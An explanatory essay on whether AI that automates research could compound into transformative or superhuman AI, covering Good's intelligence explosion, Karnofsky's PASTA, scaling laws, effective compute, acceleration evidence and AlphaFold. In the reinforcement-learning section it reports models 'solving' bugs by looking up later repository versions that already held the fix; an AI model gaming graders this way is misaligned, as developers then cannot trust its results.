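# From current AI systems to transformative AI: automated research and the path to superhuman systems

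## The argument and the terms it uses

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence powerful enough to change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One argument for expecting it is that if AI systems can do the work of scientists and engineers, they can also do the work of building AI systems, so each generation could help produce the next one sooner. Repeated often enough, this might lead from present-day AI to systems far beyond human ability, and make science and technology advance much faster along the way. The idea is about sixty years old and was pure speculation for most of that time. But AI companies now publish figures on how much of their own coding and research their models do, and much of the dispute has shifted to whether that help compounds.

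### Models, training, benchmarks and agents

A *model* is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers instead of rules written by a programmer. Most current models are artificial neural networks, in which the numbers set how strongly each artificial neuron acts on others. *Training* is the process of setting these numbers. Holden Karnofsky explains it with chess in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021). Programmers hand-wrote the rules that the chess computer Deep Blue used to judge positions, including how many points a captured queen was worth. AlphaZero, a later system, started without such rules, making random moves, and played a very large number of games against itself. After each game, the training procedure slightly adjusted the network's connections, so that the network learned to associate positions like the winner's with winning.

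The chatbots and coding systems of the 2020s are *generative models*, trained to produce text, code or images like those in a huge collection of examples. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. *When AI builds itself* (2026), a report from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a typical one called SWE-bench. It gives a model the code and a bug report from a real open-source project, and the model's fix has to pass the project's own tests. When models score close to 100%, researchers call the benchmark *saturated*, and they need a harder one to tell the models apart.

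An *agent* is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and checking results as it goes. Staff at Anthropic used to copy short snippets of code from early chatbots. Agents there now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents.

### Good's machine that designs machines

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Vernor Vinge quotes the central passage in *Technological Singularity* (1993). Good imagined a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that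 it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later quotations often drop this condition.

Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, which was wrong. His guess that it would use "vast artificial neural circuitry" has held up much better.

The weak point is the word "unquestionably". A machine might be able to design a better machine, yet the improvement might be small, slow to arrive, or harder to repeat. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers supplied a premise that would justify the word, the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems (Tom Cunningham, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). This is an empirical claim and could be false. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham,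 Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives Good's sentence as an example of a step that may not follow. If ideas become harder to find, or if a necessary input such as computing power runs short, machines can go on designing better machines while progress slows down.

### Transformative AI and PASTA

Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, wanted a term for AI with enormous effects, whether or not it resembled a human mind. His *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition leaves a lot to judgment, he added a more detailed one. AI would count if it could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drove such a transition. It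 would also count if it could perform, at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of the world's wages. Surveillance systems or autonomous weapons would count too if they became the main driver of an equally large change.

The definition sets a high threshold, which readers have tended to miss. Three years later, Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. Business writers were already using "transformative" for AI's effects on companies and comparing AI to electricity. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) places such effects far below the level of an industrial revolution. The threshold is also vague. The world economy grew many times over between 1940 and 2020, far more than between 1760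 and 1840, so someone could seriously argue that ordinary software has already helped cause a change of the required size.

Karnofsky's 2021 post uses a looser definition, AI that brings "a new, qualitatively different future", and then concentrates on one kind of AI that would do it. He calls this kind PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement), meaning AI that could take over more or less "all of the human activities" that go into speeding up science and technology. PASTA could be a single system, but Karnofsky expects many. Some would be trained to write papers or design manufacturing processes, others to judge originality or find errors, and "manager" systems would divide up the work. He doesn't expect anyone to plan the whole collection. It could grow out of separate products until together they covered everything that used to need a person.

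Most of the public debate is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can. Karnofsky made research the threshold instead, partly to avoid the baggage of that debate. A system could lack many human abilities and still change the world if it could do science. The larger reason is that the number of people limits the pace of innovation. Computers already contribute, but people still have to do some of the work, and the number of people grows slowly. AI that removed the need for people in research would remove that limit, while AI that was only a superb translator or driver would not.

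In practice, though, PASTA may not be much narrower than AGI. "All of the human activities" includes choosing problems, running laboratories and noticing that an instrument is broken. A system that could do everything that research involves would probably be able to do most other jobs too. The threshold directs attention to the abilities that would matter most for the speed of progress.

### More minds, more ideas

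Karnofsky bases his expectation of a large effect on the economics of growth. He explains his reasoning in *The Duplicator* (2021) using a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that makes instant copies of people.

On this account, growth for most of history came from a feedback loop in which people had ideas, the ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Models with this loop predict accelerating growth, and Karnofsky thinks they fit the last 5,000 years reasonably well, though he notes that researchers dispute the fit. The loop broke in the last few centuries because families had fewer children as societies became richer. Extra output then raised living standards instead of population, and growth settled at a roughly constant rate. A duplicator would restore the loop because output could again be turned into more minds.

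His toy example starts with 100 people who produce 100 units of goods and have enough ideas to raise productivity by 5%. It takes 10 units of output to make one more copy of a person. Growth is slow at first, but then the numbers become too large for the spreadsheet. In a second version, the population grows at a steady exponential rate, and the spreadsheet runs for about a thousand simulated years without trouble.

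AI workers could take the place of the copies. They could run at different speeds, and some could exist only for the length of a task. This loop has weaker requirements than Good's, which needs machines that surpass people and keep surpassing each other. Karnofsky thinks AI that is only as good as people at making more PASTA systems could be enough.

The definition of PASTA should say how large the speed-up has to be, but it doesn't. Automating every human activity in research might multiply the pace of discovery by a hundred or raise it only slightly, and it could happen so gradually that nobody sees a jump. Machines now do nearly all the calculation and much of the illustration that filled a scientist's working day in 1900, yet no explosion followed. Going from 90% to 99% automation could likewise take years of ordinary growth. Some economists avoid this vagueness by attaching numbers to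 their terms. In Cunningham's collection, Tom Davidson (2021) uses "explosive growth" for world output rising by more than 30% a year, and William Nordhaus (2021) puts his "Singularity" at 20%.

So the size of the effect depends on the growth argument, which holds only under certain conditions. Copies must be cheap enough for output to buy many of them. The number of minds must also grow faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas, a condition that Karnofsky states in a footnote and that economists have since written into equations. Even then, the acceleration would eventually end because matter and energy are finite, but Karnofsky argues that the economy could be doubling every year or every month well before it reached those limits.

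### The argument in five claims

Good's and Karnofsky's reasoning, applied to present-day AI, comes down to a chain of five claims:

1. Larger training runs and better methods keep raising what AI systems can do.
2. These capabilities extend to research: proposing ideas, running experiments and judging the results.
3. AI that does research speeds up AI research.
4. The feedback is strong enough to make AI progress accelerate.
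5. The resulting systems surpass people, and they speed up science and technology generally.

Any of several steps in the argument could be wrong while much of the rest still holds, so it is a mistake to accept or reject the argument as a whole, as people often do.

If capabilities stopped rising, existing systems could still do useful research work and make AI researchers faster. Anthropic describes a future like this, in which scaling yields less and less or chips and electricity run short, and expects major changes even with capabilities frozen at the level of mid-2026. But the acceleration would end, because it depends on each improvement in method producing a more capable system. With a hard ceiling on capability, better methods would only make the same system cheaper.

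Capabilities could also keep rising without covering all of research. Models might become excellent at running experiments but stay poor at research taste, the skill of choosing which problems and results deserve effort. People would then set the direction while AI did most of the rest. Anthropic thinks this alone would bring compounding gains, but also reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck as the volume of code has grown.

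The step from "AI speeds up AI research" to "AI progress accelerates" is the one people most often take for granted. A research team that works twice as fast gets a one-time gain. Progress keeps accelerating only if the better AI it produces adds enough research ability to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next improvement. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that this feedback is still too weak for sustained acceleration but is getting stronger. On their figures, the third claim is already true but the fourth is not, at least so far.

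Even a real acceleration might be confined to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which produce value in the wider economy. Optimising an algorithm is a verifiable task, meaning that a computer can check the result quickly and automatically, and machines have long beaten people at many well-defined problems of this kind. Progress in algorithms, mathematics and programming could therefore be much faster than progress on tasks with no quick check.

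Science could also speed up without this feedback. AI that was good at one important field and limited elsewhere would be enough, and in 2016 Karnofsky counted that possibility as a route to transformative AI. People have long asked how far a general speed-up could go. Good (1962) expected "giant strides every month" on problems such as those of medicine once ultraintelligent machines existed. Anthropic takes the possibility of self-improving AI seriously, but points out that no amount of intelligence can reveal what a drug does over decades of use until those decades have passed.

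### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

In the current debate, people use the phrase *recursive self-improvement* for different links in this chain. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sorts these uses by how strong the feedback is. Some people, among them the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply the phrase to any feedback in which AI helps make better AI. In that sense it has been going on for years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) that developers have long used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. Others, such as the researcher Nathan Lambert, reserve the phrase for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic defines it as an AI system fully autonomously designing and developing its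 own successor, and says that this has not happened.

Autonomy and acceleration can each occur without the other. An AI system might build its successor with no human help but take longer with each generation, and a laboratory of people and agents might accelerate without removing the people. Cunningham records that Jack Clark, a co-author of Anthropic's report, has used both a "maximalist" sense, in which AI designs its own successor, and a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories get a compounding speed-up in their own productivity.

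The word "self" in "recursive self-improvement" also causes confusion, and Salvaggio (2026) questions it in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the phrase, had in mind a "seed AI" designed to understand and modify itself. *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, a forum post, calls something close to this the "hard" version, in which an AI rebuilds its own workings and keeps its memories and goals. In the "easy" version, AIs replace the human researchers who develop AI, and they develop other, better AIs. The five claims need only a weaker form of the easy version, since *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the work of improvement can be spread across agents, people, automated tests and computing infrastructure.

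Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical extreme, where capabilities go to infinity in a finite time. They focus instead on *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI is enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. They distinguish both from *automatability*, the point at which AI can make technological improvements on its own at least as well as human researchers and at the same cost. Companies could reach that point and still employ people because of regulation or slow adoption, and reaching it might not lead to any lasting acceleration.

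## How scaling makes generative models more capable

The first of the five claims has the longest record of measurement. Since 2018, developers have trained language models at increasingly large scales and recorded the gains from each increase. The record starts with a narrow measure, the model's error in predicting the next word.

### From predicting text to general skills

Language models read and write *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In *pre-training*, the first phase of training, the model takes in a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training program then calculates the *loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 50% means a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1% means a loss of 4.6. The program then slightly adjusts the model's *parameters*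 (the numbers that training sets) in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, in runs that can last more than 100 days, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

Knowledge of subjects such as geography and arithmetic helps a model predict text, even though this procedure doesn't explicitly include them. Knowing the capital of Peru helps it predict what follows "The capital of Peru is", just as being able to add or program helps it predict the result of a sum or the next line of a program. Memorising the text isn't enough, because most of it is new to the model when it has to make a prediction, so the model needs knowledge that carries over from one text to another. A chatbot's answer is also a continuation of text, so the model can use the same knowledge to answer questions.

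This is a reason to expect general skills from next-token training, but it doesn't show how much skill a given amount of training will produce. OpenAI found out by scaling up pre-training by a factor of about a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) attributes much of the progress to "doing more-or-less the same thing at ever-larger scales".

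### The Chinchilla law

A company can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so it wants to know the result beforehand. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, data and training compute. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that these formulas became influential because they hold over many orders of magnitude, which means developers can use cheap small models to predict the loss of an expensive large one.

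The best-known scaling law dates from 2022. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the average loss per token at the end of pre-training.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text.
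- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable.
- A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from having only N parameters.
- B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from training on only D tokens.
- A, B, a and b are constants fitted to the data. The exponents a and b set how fast each kind of extra loss shrinks.

Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a larger model must be trained on less text. Minimising L under this constraint makes the best N grow as C^(b/(a+b)) and the best D as C^(a/(a+b)), where C is training compute. The two exponents were fairly close, so model size and the amount of text should both grow roughly with the square root of compute. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) had recommended that, for ten times the compute, developers use a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text. This led developers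 to spend most of their extra compute on larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their own approach by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, and clearly outperformed it.

The original constants contained an error, so a worked example should use the corrected ones from Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*: E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. For Chinchilla's own size and data the formula gives

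L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739.

Ten times the compute, split evenly, pays for about 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens:

L = 1.8172 + 0.0546 + 0.0493 = 1.9211.

Spending ten times as much reduces the avoidable part of the loss by a third but the total loss by less than 3%, which looks like a very poor return. The geometric average probability that the model gives to the right token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%, and no amount of scaling would take it past 16.2%.

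The formula predicts a model's error, though, not its usefulness. Developers can't use it to determine whether a model with a loss of 1.92 can fix a bug that a model with a loss of 1.97 can't. Most tokens are either easy or nearly impossible to predict, so a small change in average loss can include a large change in loss on the few tokens that determine whether a proof is correct. Developers have to run benchmarks to connect loss with ability, and that relationship is much less regular than the scaling law.

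Several groups have since rechecked the 2022 fit. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. The original paper's error margins were so narrow that justifying them would have taken over 600,000 training runs, and its constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20. The corrected fit gives about 20, which matches Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the models' sizes were ambiguous by up to 15%, but showed that this hardly affects the ratio of tokens to parameters.

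A more serious correction came from Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), who showed in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that a popular shortcut for fitting the law is biased. On the published data for Meta's Llama 3, it overestimates the best amount of text by about 60%, which would waste about $1.4 million of computing on a run of that size. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) argues that the two-variable formula often fits poorly and has no theoretical basis. Developers also have good reason to depart from the ratio. The ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a company with many users also cares about the cost of running the model, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. For this reason, Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 1,900 tokens per parameter.

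### What has driven progress since 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The main technique behind them was reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this part of the industry for a January 2026 Epoch AI newsletter, describe the process. The developer gives the model a task, such as a code repository with a failing test, and lets it make many attempts. An automatic grader scores each attempt, in this case by running the tests. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make successful strategies more likely.

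The model learns only from differences between attempts, so it learns nothing from a task it always or never solves. Several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. The grader also has to be hard to fool. Models have "solved" bugs by looking up later versions of the repository that already contained the fix, and closing such loopholes takes many rounds of revision. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 to build, and training on one takes perhaps $2,400 of compute.

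New post-training methods at first made it much cheaper to reach a given level of performance. Developers had been spending about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new methods allowed a developer to cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training using the new methods performs as well as an earlier one with $200 million and $2 million. This is how GPT-5 could outperform GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks while probably using less training compute.

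Scaling up reinforcement learning was inexpensive only while it took up a small part of the training budget. Once it takes up a large part, tripling it costs nearly as much as tripling everything, and in September 2025 Epoch AI expected developers to reach that point within about a year. The returns are also harder to predict than those of pre-training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that success rates follow an S-shaped curve that flattens at high compute. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), extrapolations in mathematics were reliable up to about twice the compute, and those in coding and planning were less reliable, whereas the pre-training laws cover many orders of magnitude. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a model can learn between a thousand and a million times less information per hour of reinforcement learning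 than per hour of pre-training.

Reasoning models also succeed partly because of the time they spend on each problem. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates that GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pre-training to match o1 on three tests of science and mathematics. But developers pay for training once, while they pay for long reasoning every time somebody uses the model.

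*Synthetic data*, which models generate, also contributes. Later models can train on successful attempts from reinforcement learning. A small model can also learn from the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Stanford HAI is more cautious about synthetic text in pre-training, where mixing it with real text can speed up training five- to tenfold but hasn't produced better final models than real text alone.

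### Effective compute: spending, hardware and software

Better methods and better data have the same effect as more training compute, so researchers measure them in the same unit, *effective compute*. This is the amount of compute an older method would have needed for the same result, and it equals training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. If a new method reaches the old performance with a quarter of the operations, it multiplies effective compute by four.

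Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), as updated in November, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× per year since 2020. Training costs have grown 3.5× per year, and chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49× per year since 2023. Multiplying the last two rates gives about 5.2× per year, which accounts for the whole increase in compute, although the rates cover different periods.

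The rate of software progress is the uncertain factor. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of about 3× or 4× a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho guesses 10× a year once reinforcement learning and other later training are included, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16× to 60× a year for 2023–2025, measured by how much less compute later models need to match an earlier model's capability.

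The split of recent progress among the factors depends heavily on which of these one believes. The shares below are on a logarithmic scale so that the factors add up.

| Source of growth in effective compute | Growth per year | Share if software grows 10× | Share if software grows 3× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | 3.5× | 32% | 46% |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 10% | 14% |
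| Software | 10× or 3× | 58% | 40% |
| All together | | about 52× a year | about 16× a year |

A deeper problem with the table is that software gains may not be separable from compute at all. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an estimate that pre-training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern components from a small Transformer (the type of network behind current language models) and measured how much extra compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Together, the components they tested improved efficiency by less than a factor of 10.

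The researchers then compared Transformers with the older LSTM networks at different scales. The Transformer was about 8 times more efficient at a modest target loss and 29 times at a more demanding one, so its advantage grew with compute. By extrapolating, they could account for an efficiency gain of 3,360 times. On a log scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes, the switch to Transformers and the switch to Chinchilla's balance of size and data. If this is right, much of what looked like a steady stream of inventions came from two old ones whose benefits grew with scale. That part of the progress would have stopped if compute had been frozen, which matters for any argument in which software improves itself without more chips.

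The experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and Ho calls the extrapolation across five orders of magnitude heroic. He also notes that in the year before he wrote, capabilities improved without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily. Both mechanisms are probably at work, but nobody has yet measured either at frontier scale.

### Has progress accelerated?

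Effective compute measures inputs. Researchers can't track outputs over several years with a single benchmark, because models quickly reach near-maximum scores on it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines dozens of benchmarks into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

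Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether such scores are rising faster than they used to. It took four metrics:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each data series. The slowest was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date. The others included a quadratic, an exponential and a pair of separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. A flexible curve can always fit past data closely, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the early data only, checked it against the following six months, then added a data point and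 repeated.

On three of the four metrics, a single straight line fit the data worse than accelerating curves did. The best fit across those three was a pair of lines, with a jump when reasoning models arrived and a trend two to three times steeper afterwards. Several other accelerating curves fit almost as well, so the test shows a speed-up but doesn't determine its shape. The WeirdML index showed no acceleration. This may be because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the tasks developers have been training on. But the index also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a real change.

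These results have limited implications for the larger argument, for two reasons. The three metrics that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Also, a pair of straight lines means that progress moved once to a faster constant rate. A new training method would produce that pattern, whereas AI that was speeding up its own improvement should bend the curve upward repeatedly.

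Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, looked for a while like such a second bend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that it represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's internal version of the index, but was roughly on trend on Epoch AI's. He thought the most likely explanations were chance or an unusually large training run. In November, Epoch AI still described growth since o1 as linear on its trends page, at 14 ECI points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

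### Text, chips, power and money

Human-written text may be the first input to run out. One set of projections cited by Stanford HAI estimates that this will happen between 2026 and 2032, and some leading researchers say the good text is already used up. In the Chinchilla formula, if the amount of training data (D) is fixed, increasing the model's size (N) cannot reduce the loss below a certain floor. Developers can repeat or paraphrase the text they have, and *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends the law to such derived tokens. Under the extended law, any fixed collection of text still has a lowest attainable loss, however much compute goes into reworking it. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) finds that once text is scarce, using compute to train a larger model helps more than using it to repeat the text further. Reinforcement learning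 avoids the text shortage but needs good tasks, and Barber and Denain's interviewees said their main bottleneck was making more of these tasks without losing quality.

The supply of AI chips is still growing quickly. By Stanford HAI's count, the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, reaching the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the leading chips. The capacity sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Frontier training compute has been growing faster than that, so the largest runs have been taking a rising share of the world's chips. That share can't rise forever, but it still has some room to grow, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

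The chips need electricity and buildings. According to Stanford HAI's 2026 report, AI data centers had 29.6 gigawatts of power capacity, about what New York state uses at its peak. A new gigawatt-scale site takes around two years to build, which limits how suddenly anyone could scale up. This hasn't stopped the growth so far, and the size of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

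Money may be the tightest limit on scaling. Grok 4, the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, took about 5×10^26 operations, some 850 times as many as Chinchilla, and cost around $500 million in 2025. If costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, a run would cost about $21 billion in 2028 and over $260 billion in 2030. Anthropic's entire spending on compute and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and has been growing 4-fold a year. So the 2028 figure is plausible for a leading company, but the 2030 figure would require revenue to keep multiplying. Epoch AI nevertheless expects the trends in training compute, cost and power to last until 2030.

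### Judgment and originality

An older objection is that scaling doesn't lead to good judgment or original ideas. Next-token training rewards a model for matching what people wrote, so more of it should produce a better mimic. The Chinchilla formula partly supports this objection, because the loss it predicts, L, is an average over all kinds of text. Passages in which a good scientist decides that a problem isn't worth the effort make up a tiny part of that text, so the loss could keep falling while the model hardly improved at making such decisions.

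This has held up fairly well as a criticism of pre-training alone, since GPT-5 got further with a new kind of training than GPT-4.5 did with more pre-training. But it has been a poor forecast of how AI systems would progress in mathematics and programming. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever works, so a model can learn methods that nobody has written down, much as AlphaZero learned chess from its own games. Epoch AI found the acceleration in these two fields, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index.

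The objection is strongest where nobody can easily check the answer. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many programs will pass the same tests even though some are much better engineered than others. Developers can have another model grade the work against a written rubric, but then the result is only as good as the rubric and the grader. A reader of Todd's essay similarly argued that a junior programmer who gets good at tasks lasting weeks doesn't thereby learn to steer a project of a million lines. Judgment might still emerge as a by-product of training on longer and longer checkable tasks. Epoch AI's four metrics provide little evidence on whether it does, because nearly everything they measure has an answer key.

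## Protein structure prediction: what a specialised scientific model automates

AlphaFold 2, a specialised model that Google DeepMind presented in 2020, is the best-documented case of AI taking over a piece of scientific work. It only predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Biologists have had it for five years, long enough for economists to measure how the research around it has changed.

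### The folding problem and the cost of experiments

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. A typical chain has several hundred amino acids and folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does in the cell. Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, so chemists want to know the shape of the place where the drug has to fit.

The order of the amino acids is easy to find because DNA encodes it and DNA sequencing is cheap. Working out the shape from that order is much harder. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, repeat a classic calculation that a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10^47 possible shapes, and that trying them all at 10^13 per second would take longer than the age of the universe. A faster search wouldn't have been enough because, as Mohnen and Gans (2026) point out in *How AI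 Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, no scoring formula was accurate enough to tell the right shape from the many wrong ones that score almost as well.

So biologists relied on experiments. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, they make the protein in host cells, purify it, grow it into a crystal and infer its structure from how the crystal scatters X-rays. Any of these steps can fail. A single structure could take months or years and cost $100,000 to $300,000. The Protein Structure Initiative, which tried to industrialise the process between 2000 and 2017, published structures for fewer than 3% of the proteins it chose. After five decades, researchers had solved the structures of about 130,000 different proteins, less than 0.1% of those whose sequences they knew. Experimental structures covered 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, according to *Highly accurate protein structure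 prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021).

### How AlphaFold 2 works

The design comes from Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. A prediction goes through five steps:

1. A search program finds the sequences of related proteins in other species and lines them up with the target. These relatives contain evidence about shape. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often makes a matching mutation in the other useful, so the two positions tend to change together over evolution.
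2. The first part of the network, the Evoformer, works on two tables. One holds the aligned sequences, and the other has an entry for every pair of amino acids in the target. In 48 rounds, the network uses each table to refine the other. It also makes the pairs agree among themselves: if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C.
3. The second part, the structure module, turns the pair table into 3D coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a rigid piece, starts with all the pieces at one point, and then moves and rotates them into place.
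4. The program feeds the result back in as new input, usually three times.
5. Along with the coordinates, the network gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. This is its estimate of how well the distances around that amino acid would match an experimental structure.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on experimental structures and on the network's own most confident predictions for proteins whose structures nobody had solved. AlphaFold 2 predicts the final shape of a protein without simulating how the chain folds.

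The confidence scores are useful but imperfect. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predictions with experimental results, in which roughly 10% of the amino acids placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of position. Berkeley Lab, whose researchers took part in that comparison, describes the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses".

The public test of such programs is CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994. The organisers hand out sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have determined but not yet released, so nobody can look up the answers. For the main score, GDT_TS, they lay the predicted structure over the real one as closely as possible, find the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions, and average the four percentages. CASP's assessors had long treated a score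 of 90 as matching the accuracy of an experiment.

According to Hill and Stein, the winners' average score rarely passed 40 up to 2016. The first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached nearly 90 in 2020. The official ranking adds up how many standard deviations each group scored above the average. The review *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports that AlphaFold 2 got 244.0 points and the runner-up, David Baker's group at the University of Washington, got 92.1.

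In July 2021 DeepMind published AlphaFold's code and a free database of its predictions. According to *AlphaFold two years on* (2024), the database grew from about 360,000 structures to 214 million in a year. That covered nearly every protein whose sequence was then known.

### What made the problem tractable

Other researchers had done most of the preparation before DeepMind entered the field. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, credits decades of experimental work and a series of earlier statistical methods. Since the 1990s, journals had required authors to deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, so a large set of correct answers was available free and in one format. The public had paid for most of this data, and replacing the 130,000 structures would cost about $13 billion at $100,000 each. Training AlphaFold 2 would cost far less, about $80,000 at 2026 cloud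 prices, on an estimate by couteiral in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*.

The field also agreed on what counted as success. GDT_TS gave developers one number to improve, and the blind contest showed which methods worked on proteins the developers hadn't seen. Predicting a protein's fold was an unusually self-contained task. Mohnen and Gans list three things structural biologists want to know about a protein: its fold, how it moves, and how it joins with other molecules. Only the fold could be stated cleanly as a computational problem.

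Some other scientific problems have these features. Weather forecasters have decades of measurements in standard formats and can check a forecast against the next day's weather. *AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), a study for the Innovation Growth Lab, mentions the weather model GraphCast and GNoME, which predicts the properties of materials. GNoME fits less clearly, because even if a material should be stable according to a calculation, somebody still has to find out how to make it. Where a problem does fit, the model needn't be large. Stanford HAI describes a genomics model with 200 million parameters that outperformed one nearly 200 times its size.

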